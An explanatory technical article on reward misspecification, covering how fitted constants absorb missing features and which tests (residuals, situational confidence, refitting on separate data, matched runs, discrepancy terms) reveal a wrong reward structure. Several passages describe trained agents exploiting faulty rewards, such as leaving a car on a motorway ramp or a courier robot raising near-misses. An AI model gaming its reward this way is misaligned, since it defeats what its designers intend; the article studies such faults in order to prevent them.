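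End-to-end learning can fall short even with much more data. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Muslimani and colleagues trained neural-network rewards on about 5,700 comparisons per person. Agents trained on these rewards averaged 1,011 points, against 2,540 for agents trained on the true reward. Nobody tested a sketch on the same comparisons, so we can't tell how much one would have helped.

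### Faults that weights can and can't correct

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty rewards for four simulators and used them to train agents with neural networks of different sizes. The table shows how many faults there were of each kind and how many lowered the true reward as the networks grew.

| Kind of fault | Meaning | Rewards | Harmful |
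|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | Right quantities, wrong relative importance | 4 | 1 |
| Ontological | Different quantities for the same concept | 4 | 3 |
| Scope | Measurement over too small an area or time | 1 | 1 |

The harmful misweighting was setting the penalty for changing lanes too low. The harmful ontological faults were using average speed in place of commuting time, ignoring political cost in a pandemic reward, and counting health risk instead of the patient's expenses in a diabetes reward. The scope fault was measuring speed only near the point where cars joined a motorway. The harmless ontological fault was rewarding a plane in a video game for surviving without shooting, when the true reward was the game score. Better pilots survived longer and scored more by passing checkpoints, so the two rewards rose together.

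Whether a misweighting is harmless depends on how strongly the agent optimises. A second misweighting in the same video game, which penalised jerky movement too little, did no harm as the network grew but lowered the true reward with longer training. In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size, so tests with smaller networks would have given little warning.

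Learned constants directly address only misweighting. Examples of good traffic control could raise the penalty for changing lanes to a sensible level, but no weight makes average speed measure commuting time. Suppose 20 cars travel along a motorway at 30 metres per second while one waits on the entry ramp. The average speed is 28.6. If the waiting car joins and all 21 then travel at 27, the average falls. Any positive weight on average speed therefore rewards leaving the car on the ramp forever, and a negative weight would reward traffic jams.

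In the diabetes simulator, Pan and colleagues put the cost of an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. Larger agents reduced the patient's risk but used so much insulin that the total cost rose. A reward based on risk alone has no term for insulin, so changing the weight on risk can't balance it against the cost of insulin. Laidlaw and colleagues later reversed this, using health as the true reward and cost as the faulty one. Which quantity is missing depends on whose interests the reward should serve, and that can't be decided by learning a weight.

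So learned constants would have directly addressed one of the five harmful faults, or two of six counting the one that appeared with longer training. The researchers invented these faults, so the proportions don't estimate how often each kind occurs. In Hungry Thirsty, where the structure was sound, bad constants alone spoiled more than half of the rewards.

### Wrong features that did little harm

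A wrong structure can also matter very little. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) simulates a building with eight zones. One program, the leader, sets the insulation and airflow. Another, the follower, controls the heating and cooling to maximise its own reward, which the leader has no access to. The leader estimates that reward from the follower's behaviour, as a weighted sum of features, and uses the estimate to predict how the follower will react to changes in the building.

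The researchers then gave the leader faulty models of the reward. Scores closer to zero are better.

| The leader's model of the controller's reward | Leader's score |
|---|---|
| Correct features | −129.6 |
| No terms for interactions between zones | −128.4 to −129.5 |
| Three rarely exercised weights fixed at wrong values | −129.9 |
| Two unnecessary features | −131.8 |
| Five unnecessary features | −130.9 |
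| Three largest temperature weights fixed at their true values | −141.4 |
| No prediction of the controller's reaction | −153.2 |

The leader did about as well without the interaction terms as with the correct features. Fixing three weights at 1 when they should have been 8, 3 and 8 also caused almost no loss, because the controller's behaviour contained little evidence about them and the method already gave them little influence. Unnecessary features lowered performance by a point or two.

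The score measures how well the leader did, not how accurately it inferred the reward. Fixing three weights at their true values made the result worse. A leader that knew the controller's true reward also did worse, scoring between −155.8 and −171.4 in the tests with interactions, because its updates became unstable. The inferred reward was smoother than the true one, and this seems to have helped the leader more than accuracy would have.

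The leader also had two protections that most uses of a learned reward lack. After every change to the building, Kusaka and colleagues had the controller adapt and the leader infer the reward again from the controller's new behaviour, so the inference always used current evidence. The controller also never trained on the inferred reward, so it couldn't exploit gaps in it. A courier robot that trains on a reward learned once, from old trips, has neither protection. The tests with faulty models also used only three training runs each.

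### Which errors shrink and which move

Errors in the weights shrink when the sketch lists the right quantities and the examples vary in all of them. In Hungry Thirsty, ranking a run that alternates between food and water above one that only drinks would be evidence against the reward that keeps the agent at the water. But the examples would have to include a layout with food and water in distant corners, because many faulty rewards worked when the corners were adjacent.

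For rare events, learning the constants mostly replaces error from the designer's guess with error from limited data. A crash penalty learned from cautious drivers may be large enough to deter every risk they faced but too small to deter one they never considered.

When a quantity is wrong or missing, learning the weights usually moves the error into behaviour the recordings don't cover, as it did for the courier. A fitted weight on average speed would look sensible in ordinary traffic until an agent learned to block the ramp.

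Compared with end-to-end learning, a sketch moves error from a network that nobody can read to a list of features. If the robot arm in Bobu and colleagues' experiments carries coffee over a laptop, its designer can see that the list has no laptop feature and teach one with about ten traces. With a reward learned end to end, the designer can only collect more demonstrations, and in those experiments increasing the number of demonstrations from one to ten brought no steady improvement.

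## Which tests reveal a wrong structure behind fitted constants?

A designer can teach a robot a feature such as distance to a laptop only after noticing that the reward lacks it. The algorithm returns constants for any sketch, including one that lacks the feature, so the designer usually needs a separate test to find the omission.

### How rational does the person appear?

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses β, the reliability number in the exponential rule, to warn of a wrong structure. Most methods fix β in advance. Here the robot infers it along with the weights, because a missing feature can make a careful person look careless. The robot treats a low β as a sign that it can't explain the person's behavior. Bobu and colleagues call the inferred value situational confidence.

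In the sketch, each trajectory's cost is a weighted sum of its features, and the exponential rule makes lower-cost trajectories more probable. At β = 0, every trajectory is equally likely. Because only the product of β and the weights affects the predictions, the method fixes the length of the weight vector at 1. The robot starts with equal probability on every combination of 19 weight vectors and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, then updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each demonstration. It can flag possible misspecification if the most probable β is below a threshold for every weight vector. A low β for just one vector means only that those weights are wrong.

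In the main example, a robot arm moves a cup from a shelf to a table with a laptop on it. The sketch has features for speed, distance from the table and closeness to the laptop. When a simulated demonstration kept the cup as close to the table as possible, the correct weights were the most probable, with the highest β. When a real person attempted the same task, the correct weights were again the most probable, but with a lower β. When a simulated demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, which the sketch doesn't measure, the probability spread over all the weight vectors and concentrated at the lowest values of β.

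Twelve people then guided a real arm in four situations.

| What people tried to do | In the sketch? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | 10 of 12 demonstrations gave the correct weights with high confidence |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | Low confidence for all weights |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | Some demonstrations gave high confidence that the laptop mattered |
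| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | One demonstration gave no clear answer, but all 12 together gave the correct weights |

From the different starting position, a path away from the body often led away from the laptop too. The robot's model had no feature for distance from the body, so it fit these demonstrations with the laptop feature and gave high confidence to the wrong explanation. Other participants avoided their body but ignored the laptop, and their demonstrations gave low confidence. With all 12 combined, confidence stayed fairly low, but only because some people happened to take a path that led away from the body and not from the laptop.

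In the table task, the feature sums the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, so the best path lowers the cup immediately and then slides it along. Most people lowered it gradually. The formula arguably didn't capture what people mean by keeping a cup close to the table, so the resulting doubt may not be a false alarm, even though the feature was on the list.

The threshold is also hard to set, because clumsy demonstrations can lower β even when no feature is missing. The most probable β was 100 for one good demonstration of avoiding the laptop, but about 1 for all 12 demonstrations together, because two people had strayed too close.

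Bobu and colleagues also adapted the method to corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it works. The robot has to respond almost immediately, so it uses a shortcut:

β̂ = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)].

Here u is the push, u\* is the smallest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ sets how much people mind the effort. Pushing the cup straight down lowers it efficiently, so β̂ is large. If someone turns the cup upright and it happens to sink a little, a much smaller push would have lowered it as far, so β̂ is small and the robot mostly ignores the push.

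In a user study, 12 people corrected a robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In half of the tasks, the sketch lacked the feature they were correcting. In those tasks, the robot that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the ideal feature values than one that learned from every push at full strength (p = 0.001). When the feature was present, the two did equally well (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning with the robot that estimated β (p = 0.0046).

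The benefit was limited, since the robot never learned the missing feature and only avoided false conclusions about the others. The researchers had also trained it to recognize low confidence, using earlier pushes that they had labelled as explainable or not. A designer who doesn't know that a feature is missing couldn't supply those labels.

Bobu and colleagues say their method's biggest limitation may be that the sketch can still seem to explain input from outside it well, so the robot mistakes a missing feature for slight noise. The risk grows with richer sketches, and only more varied input reduces it. The method also can't distinguish a wrong sketch from a wrong model of how people choose. The garden owner from earlier made no mistakes but had a fitted β of 1.39. A designer could reasonably read that number as carelessness or as a warning about the sketch.

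In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), the robot stops updating its weights and asks the person to teach it a new feature if β̂ falls below the threshold. Bobu and colleagues' 2022 feature-teaching method uses the same trigger. More recently, Merker and colleagues replaced the single β with one value per feature. That study and its follow-up take the list of candidate features as given, so they can detect gaps in the teaching but not features missing from the list.

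### What the fit leaves over

If the examples have numerical scores, a designer can check the residuals, the differences between the actual scores and the fitted ones. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) did this in *Autorubric* with 1,240 student answers to four university chemistry questions. The data listed each answer's total score and which criteria it met, but not how many points each criterion was worth, so they recovered the points by least squares.

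| Question | Range of fitted weights | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95–1.97 | 0.994 |
| 2 | 0.96–2.04 | 0.986 |
| 3 | 1.00–2.00 | 0.542 |
| 4 | 0.98–2.00 | 0.985 |

R² is the share of variation in scores that the fit explains. For question 3, the fit leaves nearly half the variation unexplained, yet its weights look the best of all. Each is 1.00 or 2.00, and they add up to exactly 9, the maximum score. A reviewer who saw only the weights would probably trust this question most.

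Rao and Callison-Burch found 13 answers that had received all 9 points although the graders had ticked none of the criteria, because the graders had judged these answers as a whole. The second cause they give for the low R² is less convincing. Graders had adjusted 17.1% of the scores by one or two points, but the regression subtracts those adjustments before fitting. The 13 answers nearly explain the low R² by themselves, since each is 9 points off and, given the published spread of scores, together they would bring R² down to roughly 0.5.

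The regression has no constant term, so an answer that meets no criteria gets a predicted score of zero whatever the weights are. The 13 answers that met no criteria therefore had no influence on the weights and showed up only in the residuals.

The pattern of the residuals is more informative than their size. Careless grading would scatter errors in both directions, but these 13 answers all missed by the same amount and all lacked ticks, which suggests a grading rule that isn't on the list. Comparisons allow a similar check. The sketch predicts the garden owner's choice wrongly 20% of the time. If someone has recorded the weather, sorting the wrong predictions by weather shows that they all fell on wet days.

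Residuals can also restore something like the failure report of Solar-Lezama's solver. *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* (Wilkinson and Lanyon, 2023) describes history matching, which discards every set of constants whose predictions miss the data by more than the known errors allow, rather than looking for the best set. The limit is commonly based on three standard deviations. If no set remains, either the structure or the estimate of the errors is wrong. For question 3, no weights would bring the 13 answers within any sensible limit.

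All these checks compare the sketch with the recorded data. The courier robot's penalty of 2 per hard braking would pass every one, because it leaves no residual on the recorded trips and an owner choosing between such trips would look perfectly rational.

### Fitting again on separate data

A constant that measures something real should have the same value when fitted to different data sets. Wilkinson and Lanyon warn that a misspecified model may instead give incompatible values. Suppose the courier company has a second site, where trips contain three near-misses for every two hard brakings instead of one near-miss for every two. The absorption formula then gives a penalty of 4 × 3/2 = 6. If the designer pools the two sites, with equally many trips and the same spread of brakings at each, the fit returns 4. The table gives the error, which is the learned reward minus the true one, for a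 trip with four hard brakings.

| Data used for the fit | Learned penalty | Error at the first site | Error at the second site |
|---|---|---|---|
| First site | 2 | 0 | +16 |
| Second site | 6 | −16 | 0 |
| Both sites | 4 | −8 | +8 |

The data from each site fit perfectly on their own, so the problem appears only when the sites are compared. In the pooled fit, every trip with hard braking has a negative error at the first site and a positive error at the second. The designer can then ask what differs between the sites.

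To test the structure, the designer needs trips with other drivers, streets or traffic. Randomly splitting the first site's trips in two can detect overfitting, where a model has learned the noise in its data, but it wouldn't reveal the omission, because both halves would give a penalty of 2. Trips from a second site wouldn't reveal it either if the ratio of near-misses to brakings happened to be the same there.

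With real data, the constants also differ by chance. If each penalty has a standard error of 0.5, the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.7. A gap of 1 point could then easily be due to chance, but a gap of 4 points is far too large. These standard errors come from the fit, so they can be too small if the structure is wrong.

### When people want different things

Constants can also differ because people have different preferences. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) examined seven data sets in which people had compared answers, most of them written by language models. It used a neural network to find how paired answers tended to differ, a language model to describe each difference in words, and a regression to estimate how each difference affected people's choices.

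Some effects had opposite signs in different data sets. Reddit users preferred informal answers and jokes, while annotators in two other data sets disliked them. On LMArena, a site where the public votes on answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. But in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data set, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14 points. A stability test would flag these weights even if the list of features were complete.

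The courier company could face the same problem. Suppose near-misses play no part in the scores, and the second site's manager dislikes hard braking three times as much as the first site's manager does. The fits would again return 2 and 6. To find out which explanation is right, the company can ask the first manager to score the second site's trips. A fitted penalty of 6 would mean the trips differ in something the sketch leaves out, while a penalty of 2 would mean the managers differ.

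The data sets that Movva and colleagues used don't allow this swap, because the requests and answers differ along with the people. The same person might prefer a joke in a Reddit thread but not in a conversation about abortion, in which case the missing feature is the setting. Movva and colleagues found better evidence of personal differences within a single data set, Community Alignment, where giving each annotator their own weights on some features improved predictions of new choices.

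Separate weights can hide an omission, though. If the courier company used a penalty of 2 at one site and 6 at the other, the residuals would disappear and nobody would look for near-misses. The same could happen if an algorithm fitted rubric weights separately for each task.

### Implausible signs and sizes

An easier test is to read the constants as trade-offs. At one point per minute, a penalty of 2 means the robot will accept a delay of up to two minutes to avoid braking hard once, which sounds reasonable. The second site's penalty of 6 might make a reviewer wonder why anyone would accept a six-minute delay to avoid the same event.

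A wrong sign is easier to spot. Suppose careful drivers at a third site brake hard for pedestrians, so each extra hard braking is associated with 0.5 fewer near-misses. If the fit can also adjust the starting value of 10, it will give a bonus of 2 points for every hard braking, which few reviewers would accept. But if the designer has ruled out bonuses for braking, the fit will probably stop at a penalty of zero, which looks harmless. A constant at the edge of its permitted range is therefore as suspect as one with the wrong sign. In the heart-cell study, two of the eight fitted constants ended at such a limit.

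Knox and colleagues used eight simple checks of this general kind to review rewards for self-driving cars, and many of the checks apply to any reward that scores whole runs. But a published reward may be hard to understand from the paper alone. To describe ten of the rewards fully, the team typically had to correspond in detail with the papers' authors.

Sensible constants are weak evidence that the structure is sound, as the perfect whole numbers in the chemistry question show. An odd constant doesn't always indicate a fault, either. In OpenAI's rule-based rewards, a weight might be large only because it had to offset a quirk of the existing reward model.

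### Comparison with a more flexible model

A large residual could mean that the formula combines its features badly or that a feature is missing. Economists have a measure that helps to separate the two. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) compares a theory's prediction error with the lowest error that any formula could achieve from the same inputs:

completeness = (E_naive − E_model) / (E_naive − E_best).

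E_naive is the error of a crude guess, such as always predicting the average. Researchers can estimate E_best with a lookup table of the average outcome for each combination of inputs, or with a flexible machine learning model if the data are too sparse for a table.

*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) explains that if completeness is low, a better formula with the same inputs could improve the predictions. If completeness is high and the error is still large, only new inputs will help. The pooled courier data illustrate the second case. A ten-minute trip with four hard brakings has a true reward of −8 at the first site and −24 at the second. Given only minutes and brakings, the best prediction a lookup table can make is −16, which is what the sketch gives. Completeness is 100%, but the reward is 8 points off on every such trip, so the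 designer should look for a missing input rather than a better formula.

In one of Liang's examples, a standard model of how people learn in a repeated game was only about 30% complete. Researchers examined which inputs the flexible models relied on and found that players sorted their possible moves into two classes. With this added, the standard model predicted as well as the best flexible one.

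The flexible model must be trained on the original examples to test the list of features itself. Movva and colleagues compared their readable features with a reward model trained on the full text of the answers. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's gain over guessing. They achieved 84% of the gain available from the numerical summaries of the text, which the network had used to derive the features. So part of the shortfall came from the summaries rather than the choice of readable features.

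This comparison would find nothing at the courier's first site. Hard braking already predicts the scores perfectly there, so even a network with video of every trip couldn't beat the sketch.

A sketch can also match the flexible model because it can fit almost anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) reports completeness together with restrictiveness, which measures how badly a model fits randomly generated data. A score of 0 means the model can fit any pattern, and 1 means it does no better than a simple baseline. According to Liang, a popular version of prospect theory, which describes how people value gambles, scores only 0.28 on gambles with two outcomes, so its close fit to real choices there is weak evidence that its structure is right. A reward designer can run a rough version of this test by shuffling the scores among the runs and fitting again. If the shuffled scores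 fit nearly as well as the real ones, the original fit is no evidence for the sketch.

### Cases the examples left out

In the heart-cell study, most of the closely fitting sets of constants passed the usual validation but failed the drug test. The courier's designer likewise needs to test trips that differ from the recorded ones. A single score from the owner for the optimised trip, with its three near-misses and no braking, would expose the error.

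The designer has to think of such a trip first. One way to find candidates is to match two trips on every listed feature and let everything else vary. Suppose both trips take ten minutes and include four hard brakings, but on one the robot passes very close to a group of children. The sketch scores them equally whatever its constants are, so if people consistently prefer one, the sketch lacks something they care about. An algorithm that chooses its own questions would skip this pair, as with the wet and dry grass. Many matched pairs will differ in nothing important, so the designer may need to test a fair number.

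Software can help with the search. Liang describes a 2019 study of a simple model of how people play games, which assumes that each player expects the opponent to choose at random. The researchers trained an algorithm on existing experiments to predict how accurate the model would be in a given game, generated new games where the model should do badly, and had people play them. The model predicted poorly in those games, and people's choices followed a consistent pattern that another model explained better. But an algorithm like this needs some past errors to learn from, and the courier's first site has none.

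A flexible model can't replace human judgment on unusual runs. Liang reports a comparison of models of risky choice in which flexible models predicted better than economic ones on data like their training data, but worse on data with different gambles.

### Judging an agent trained on the reward

Training an agent also turns up unusual cases, because the agent searches for whatever behaviour earns the most reward. People who haven't seen the reward can then judge that behaviour. In Gran Turismo, the adjusted reward agreed almost perfectly with the reference on recorded laps, but retraining then revealed extra collisions.

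A bad verdict on the agent's runs could be due to the reward or to the agent's training. To tell which, the designer can first use the learned reward to score those runs and some runs that people like. If the runs people like score higher, the agent's training may be at fault. If they score lower, the problem is in the reward, and the designer can add the newly judged runs to the examples and fit the constants again.

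The refit fails for the courier. The optimised trip has no braking, so it gets 10 − 9 − (penalty × 0) = 1 point whatever the penalty is, while the owner scores it −11. No constant can close that gap, so the structure must be wrong. By contrast, the robot whose sketch has a feature for lava but whose examples contained none had a reward with the right structure and too little data. A few judged drives through lava would correct the lava feature's weight, and the new constants would fit the old and new drives together.

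This procedure works only if the judges notice the fault. Someone who checks delivery times but never watches the trips won't see a near-miss. The agent also has to find the loophole during training, and a longer run or a different agent may find other loopholes.

### Which tests to run first

The table lists the tests roughly from least to most work. The last column gives each test's result for the courier's penalty of 2, fitted at the first site.

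| Test | Extra cost | What it can detect | Courier's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs and sizes | A few hours of reading | Trade-offs that nobody would choose | Passes |
| Residuals | Almost none after the fit | Patterns of error in the recorded data | Passes |
| Situational confidence | More computing | Behaviour that no listed feature explains | Passes |
| More flexible model | More computing and often more data | Whether the formula or the inputs limit the fit | Passes |
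| Refit on separate data | Another set of examples | Stand-ins whose link to a missing quantity varies | Fails if the sites differ |
| Unusual or matched runs | New runs and human judgments | Omissions that affect the chosen runs | Fails if near-misses vary |
| Judgment of a trained agent | Full training and human judges | Faults that the agent exploits and the judges notice | Fails if judges see the near-misses |

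The tests that take little effort are worth running because a failure can keep a designer from training on a bad reward. A pass is much less informative because these tests reuse the original examples. If braking perfectly tracks near-misses in those examples, they contain no evidence that the two are different.

Among the tests that need new evidence, matched runs probably give most designers the most information for their effort. They require no training and can reveal an omission even when the original fit is perfect. How hard they are to carry out depends on the task. Two answers from a language model are easy to produce and compare, but nobody should stage near-misses with real pedestrians, so the courier's designer would need a simulator. Its streets would have to contain pedestrians even though the reward has no feature for them.

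## What can be done when the structure is wrong?

If a test shows what a reward lacks, the designer can often repair the structure. The courier company could install a sensor for near-misses, a person can teach a robot arm a new feature, and a rubric writer can group criteria so that meeting the easy ones doesn't make up for failing a critical one. The designer can also constrain a hole to close a loophole they already know about. But a test may show only that something is missing, and some quantities are too hard to measure, and in those cases the designer has to work with a structure they know is wrong.

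### A term for what the model leaves out

Scientists who calibrate computer models are often in this position. In 2001, Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed adding a discrepancy term, a flexible extra part that represents whatever the model's structure omits. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, writes the approach as

z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε.

Here z is a measurement taken under conditions x, η is the model's prediction with constants θ, δ is the discrepancy and ε is noise. Kennedy and O'Hagan described δ with a Gaussian process, a statistical tool for estimating unknown curves. It initially assumes that the curve is smooth and probably close to zero, then adjusts the estimate to fit the data.

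Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, examined this idea using a simple machine that turns effort x into work. The model predicts βx units of work, where the constant β is the machine's efficiency and has a true value of 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction and produces 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x). At an effort of 4, for example, it produces 2.17 units of work instead of 2.6.

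Without a discrepancy term, the fit lowers β to account for the friction, by an amount that depends on the data. With unlimited measurements, β settles at 0.605 if the efforts range from 0.1 to 2, and at 0.529 if they range from 2 to 6.

A discrepancy term should allow the estimate of β to reach its true value. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (Li and Xiong, 2022) lists the estimates from Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan's study next to those from its own method, for efforts between 0.2 and 4.

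| How the fit treats the discrepancy | Estimated efficiency (true value 0.65) |
|---|---|
| No discrepancy term, unlimited data | 0.566 |
| Vague term, 61 measurements | 0.533 |
| Informed term, 61 measurements | 0.638 |
| Li and Xiong, average discrepancy of zero over all efforts | 0.574 |
| Li and Xiong, average discrepancy of zero for efforts up to 1 | 0.629 |
| Li and Xiong, true average discrepancy supplied | 0.650 |

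The vague term δ made the estimate of β worse. For any value of β, some curve δ makes up the difference between βx and the real output. An efficiency β of 0.65 needs a curve that falls further and further below zero, while 0.5 needs one that lies mostly above it. Both fit the measurements equally well, so the choice between them depends on the starting assumption about δ, which was wrong in this case. Although the vague term still missed the true value of β, it had one advantage. According to O'Hagan, it gave a much wider range of uncertainty for β, and the range didn't narrow around a wrong value as data accumulated.

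The informed term used some knowledge of friction to require that the discrepancy be zero and flat at zero effort, and falling at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. That was enough to bring the estimate close to the truth. Li and Xiong point out that such detailed information about the slope of an unknown curve is hard to get. Their method only requires the designer to state the average discrepancy over some range of conditions. A designer who knows that friction hardly matters at low effort can set the average to zero there and get an estimate of 0.629.

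Li and Xiong prove that, given enough data, a condition of this kind makes the constant unique, but the constant can still be wrong. In another of their examples, a ball falls through air for one second, the model ignores air resistance, and the true gravitational acceleration is 10. Assuming that the discrepancy averages zero over the whole fall gives an estimate of 7.64, while assuming this only for the first half second gives 8.86. Only someone who already knew the effect of air resistance could pick the condition that leads to 10.

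Prediction is easier than finding the constants, at least within the range of the data. With the vague term, O'Hagan's predictions at an effort of 1.5 were accurate and improved with more measurements. At an effort of 6, outside the measured range, more measurements didn't help. Far from the data, a Gaussian process returns to zero, so the original model predicts alone. Knowing the true efficiency wouldn't fix this. The real output at an effort of 6 is 3.0, and the model predicts 3.9 with the true value of 0.65 but 3.4 with the wrong value of 0.566. The wrong value does better because it partly accounts for friction. To predict well outside the measured range, a scientist needs both the right constant and the right discrepancy for conditions nobody has measured, which O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging".

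### When can constants and discrepancy be told apart?

Recent work hasn't removed this difficulty. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) reports that statisticians still widely regard Kennedy and O'Hagan's approach as the best for predictions within the range of the data, but that the starting assumption about the discrepancy can keep influencing the constants however much data they collect. *Computer code validation via mixture model estimation* (2026) describes a control experiment on artificial data in which the algorithm recovered the model's constants stably when it was given the exact discrepancy, but nobody can supply that outside a simulation.

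A popular remedy is to restrict the discrepancy mathematically. Plumlee (2017), in *Bayesian Calibration of Inexact Computer Models*, requires it to be orthogonal to the model's gradient, so it cannot contain any pattern the constants could have produced. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026) describes an orthogonality constraint as a way to reduce confusion between the discrepancy and the constants.

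For a weighted sum of features, though, this requirement leads back to ordinary least squares. Changing the weights only adds or subtracts multiples of the features, so the discrepancy has to be uncorrelated with every feature in the data, and only the least-squares weights leave such a remainder. The simple machine's estimate is again 0.566, and the courier's reward has the same penalty of 2 for hard braking, which includes the effect of near-misses. Orthogonality determines which of many equally good answers to report, and for these models it selects the one in which the constants have absorbed as much of the structure's error as they can.

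Measuring more kinds of output is more promising, because a constant that compensates for an error in one output will usually spoil another. In *Posterior Geometry and Identifiability in Multi-Response Bayesian Calibration*, van Beek, Dawson and colleagues (2026) fitted models that predict several quantities from the same constants. In one test problem, prediction error fell from between 0.395 and 0.465 with one output to 0.215 with three. In a second, it fell from about 0.6 to 0.4. Some constants needed only one or two outputs, while others needed all three. Van Beek and colleagues say their method can't guarantee finding the constants' true values.

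A reward designer could imitate this by asking for several scores. The courier's owner, for example, could rate each trip once for the condition of the parcels and once for safety on the street. If braking damaged parcels, the parcel rating would fall as braking increased. If only the safety rating falls, the penalty of 2 has to do with safety, and the designer can ask what makes these trips dangerous. The designer still has to find the missing quantity, but there are fewer possibilities to check, and the extra rating takes the owner a few more seconds per trip.

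### A learned remainder in a reward

In a reward, the discrepancy term would be a neural network added to the sketch. The courier's reward becomes

10 − minutes − ?? × hard brakings + d(trip),

where d is a network that watches the video of each trip. At the first site, where the recorded trips have one near-miss for every two hard brakings, many combinations fit perfectly. The penalty could be 2 with d at zero. It could also be 0, with d subtracting 4 points per near-miss, which is the true reward. A network trained to stay close to zero would favour the penalty of 2, and the extra term would change nothing.

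When the designer pools the two sites, the best single penalty is 4, which leaves errors in opposite directions at the two sites for the term to correct. The network can remove these errors by learning to recognise near-misses. If the second site has tram tracks, the network can also remove them by adding 2 points per braking on streets without tracks and subtracting 2 on streets with them. Both solutions fit every recorded trip, but under the tram-track solution, the optimised trip from earlier, with three near-misses and no braking, still earns 1 point instead of −11.

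So the remainder improves the fit but brings back a part of the reward that nobody can read, which the written structure was supposed to avoid. It also gives the agent something new to exploit, because training pushes the agent towards whatever trips make d large, including trips unlike any in the recordings, much as it led the robot arm in Tien and colleagues' experiments to spin.

The designer can limit the damage by capping the network's output, d. If d stays between −3 and 3, it can change the difference between any two trips by at most 6 points, and this limits the repair as much as the damage. Here the errors on ordinary trips are already 8 points and the optimised trip is overrated by 12, so a cap tight enough to make the network safe would leave it too weak to correct the reward.

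The remainder may be more useful as a diagnostic. Wilkinson and Lanyon suggest fitting a discrepancy and examining it for clues about how to improve the model. The courier's designer could list the trips on which d is largest, watch them, notice the near-misses and write a feature for them. They can then discard the network before any agent trains on it. This takes someone's time, and the clue may be hard to interpret, for example if the trips differed in both tram tracks and near-misses.

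If nobody finds the missing feature, the designer can at least stop misreading the constant. Wilkinson and Lanyon describe global climate models in which the "viscosity" of the ocean has to be far higher than that of real seawater because of how the models divide up the underlying equations. Researchers understand the cause, so they don't mistake the number for a property of water. The designer can easily note in the courier's code that the braking penalty also stands for other dangers. The note won't change the robot's behaviour, but it will make the next engineer less likely to reuse the number for a robot that brakes differently.

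### Leaving out what the structure can't explain

The designer can also remove data instead of adding to the model. The braking penalty absorbs near-misses because the algorithm fits the constants to every score, including the part that the sketch can't express. *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models* (Yang, Semie and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by dropping the observations that its model can't match.

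Their model simulates the atmosphere, and they varied 34 of its constants. Among the targets were the heat radiation that leaves the planet and the heat that clouds trap, each averaged over bands of latitude. No setting in their 100 initial simulations matched the global averages of both. Since each simulation is expensive, they trained a fast statistical stand-in for each target, using only the two constants that affected it most. The method then works as follows:

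1. The software draws a million sets of constants and checks which of them bring each target within about two standard deviations of the observed value.
2. It drops any target that, by itself, would rule out nearly all the sets.
3. Among targets that depend on the same two constants, it looks for pairs that hardly any set can satisfy together. It drops the target that occurs in the most such pairs, and repeats this until the conflicts are gone.
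4. It combines the remaining requirements across all the constants. If no set survives, it draws about a hundred times as many. If there are still none, it drops further targets until some survive.

The extra draws in the last step matter because a search can find no acceptable constants even when some exist. If the data limit each of five constants to 5% of its range, only about three in ten million sets of constants are acceptable, and a million draws will probably miss them all. Solar-Lezama's solver avoids this problem when it can rule out every value in a sketch.

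After two rounds, the best simulation had smaller errors than the model's default settings on all six target quantities. Yang and colleagues then reran the second round with looser settings, which tolerated larger mismatches and kept more of the suspect targets. One of these was rainfall between 45 and 50 degrees south, which the model couldn't match and the stricter version had excluded. In the looser version, this target alone confined one constant, the size at which cloud ice turns to snow, to a narrow range. The constant therefore looked well determined, but the range was wrong, and it pushed the heat trapped by clouds near 50 degrees north further from the observations.

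The looser version's two best simulations did better than the stricter version's two best on one measure. Their global radiation biases added up to 5.8 and 6.6 watts per square metre, against 6.8 and 7.1, although most of their errors across the globe were larger. Opposite errors at different latitudes can cancel in a global average. Yang and colleagues also caution that tolerance might do less harm in methods that, unlike theirs, give targets different weights.

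Dropping a target can greatly increase the error in it, as another of their tests shows. They dropped the heat trapped by clouds entirely, to give priority to the radiation leaving the planet. In the two best simulations, the bias in outgoing radiation fell to 0.2 watts per square metre or less, but the bias in trapped heat grew to about 5, compared with 1.2 and 3.2 in the stricter version.

### Dropping comparisons

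The equivalent for preference data would be to drop comparisons that no constants can satisfy together. Suppose the garden's owner answers 40 questions about whether to cross the lawn or take the five-minute detour, 30 on dry days and 10 on wet ones. The dry-day answers fit only a weight on grass below 0.5, and the wet-day answers fit only a weight above it. Each wet-day answer therefore conflicts with 30 others, and each dry-day answer conflicts with 10. A rule that drops the answers with the most conflicts would remove all 10 wet-day answers and keep the rest.

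The remaining 30 answers fit perfectly, and the weight now describes the owner's real view of dry grass. But the robot will cross the lawn on every wet day, and the data that would have revealed the mistake are gone. When the software drops a target in the atmosphere model, neighbouring latitudes are similar enough to retain some of its information, but the dry-day answers contain no information about wet grass.

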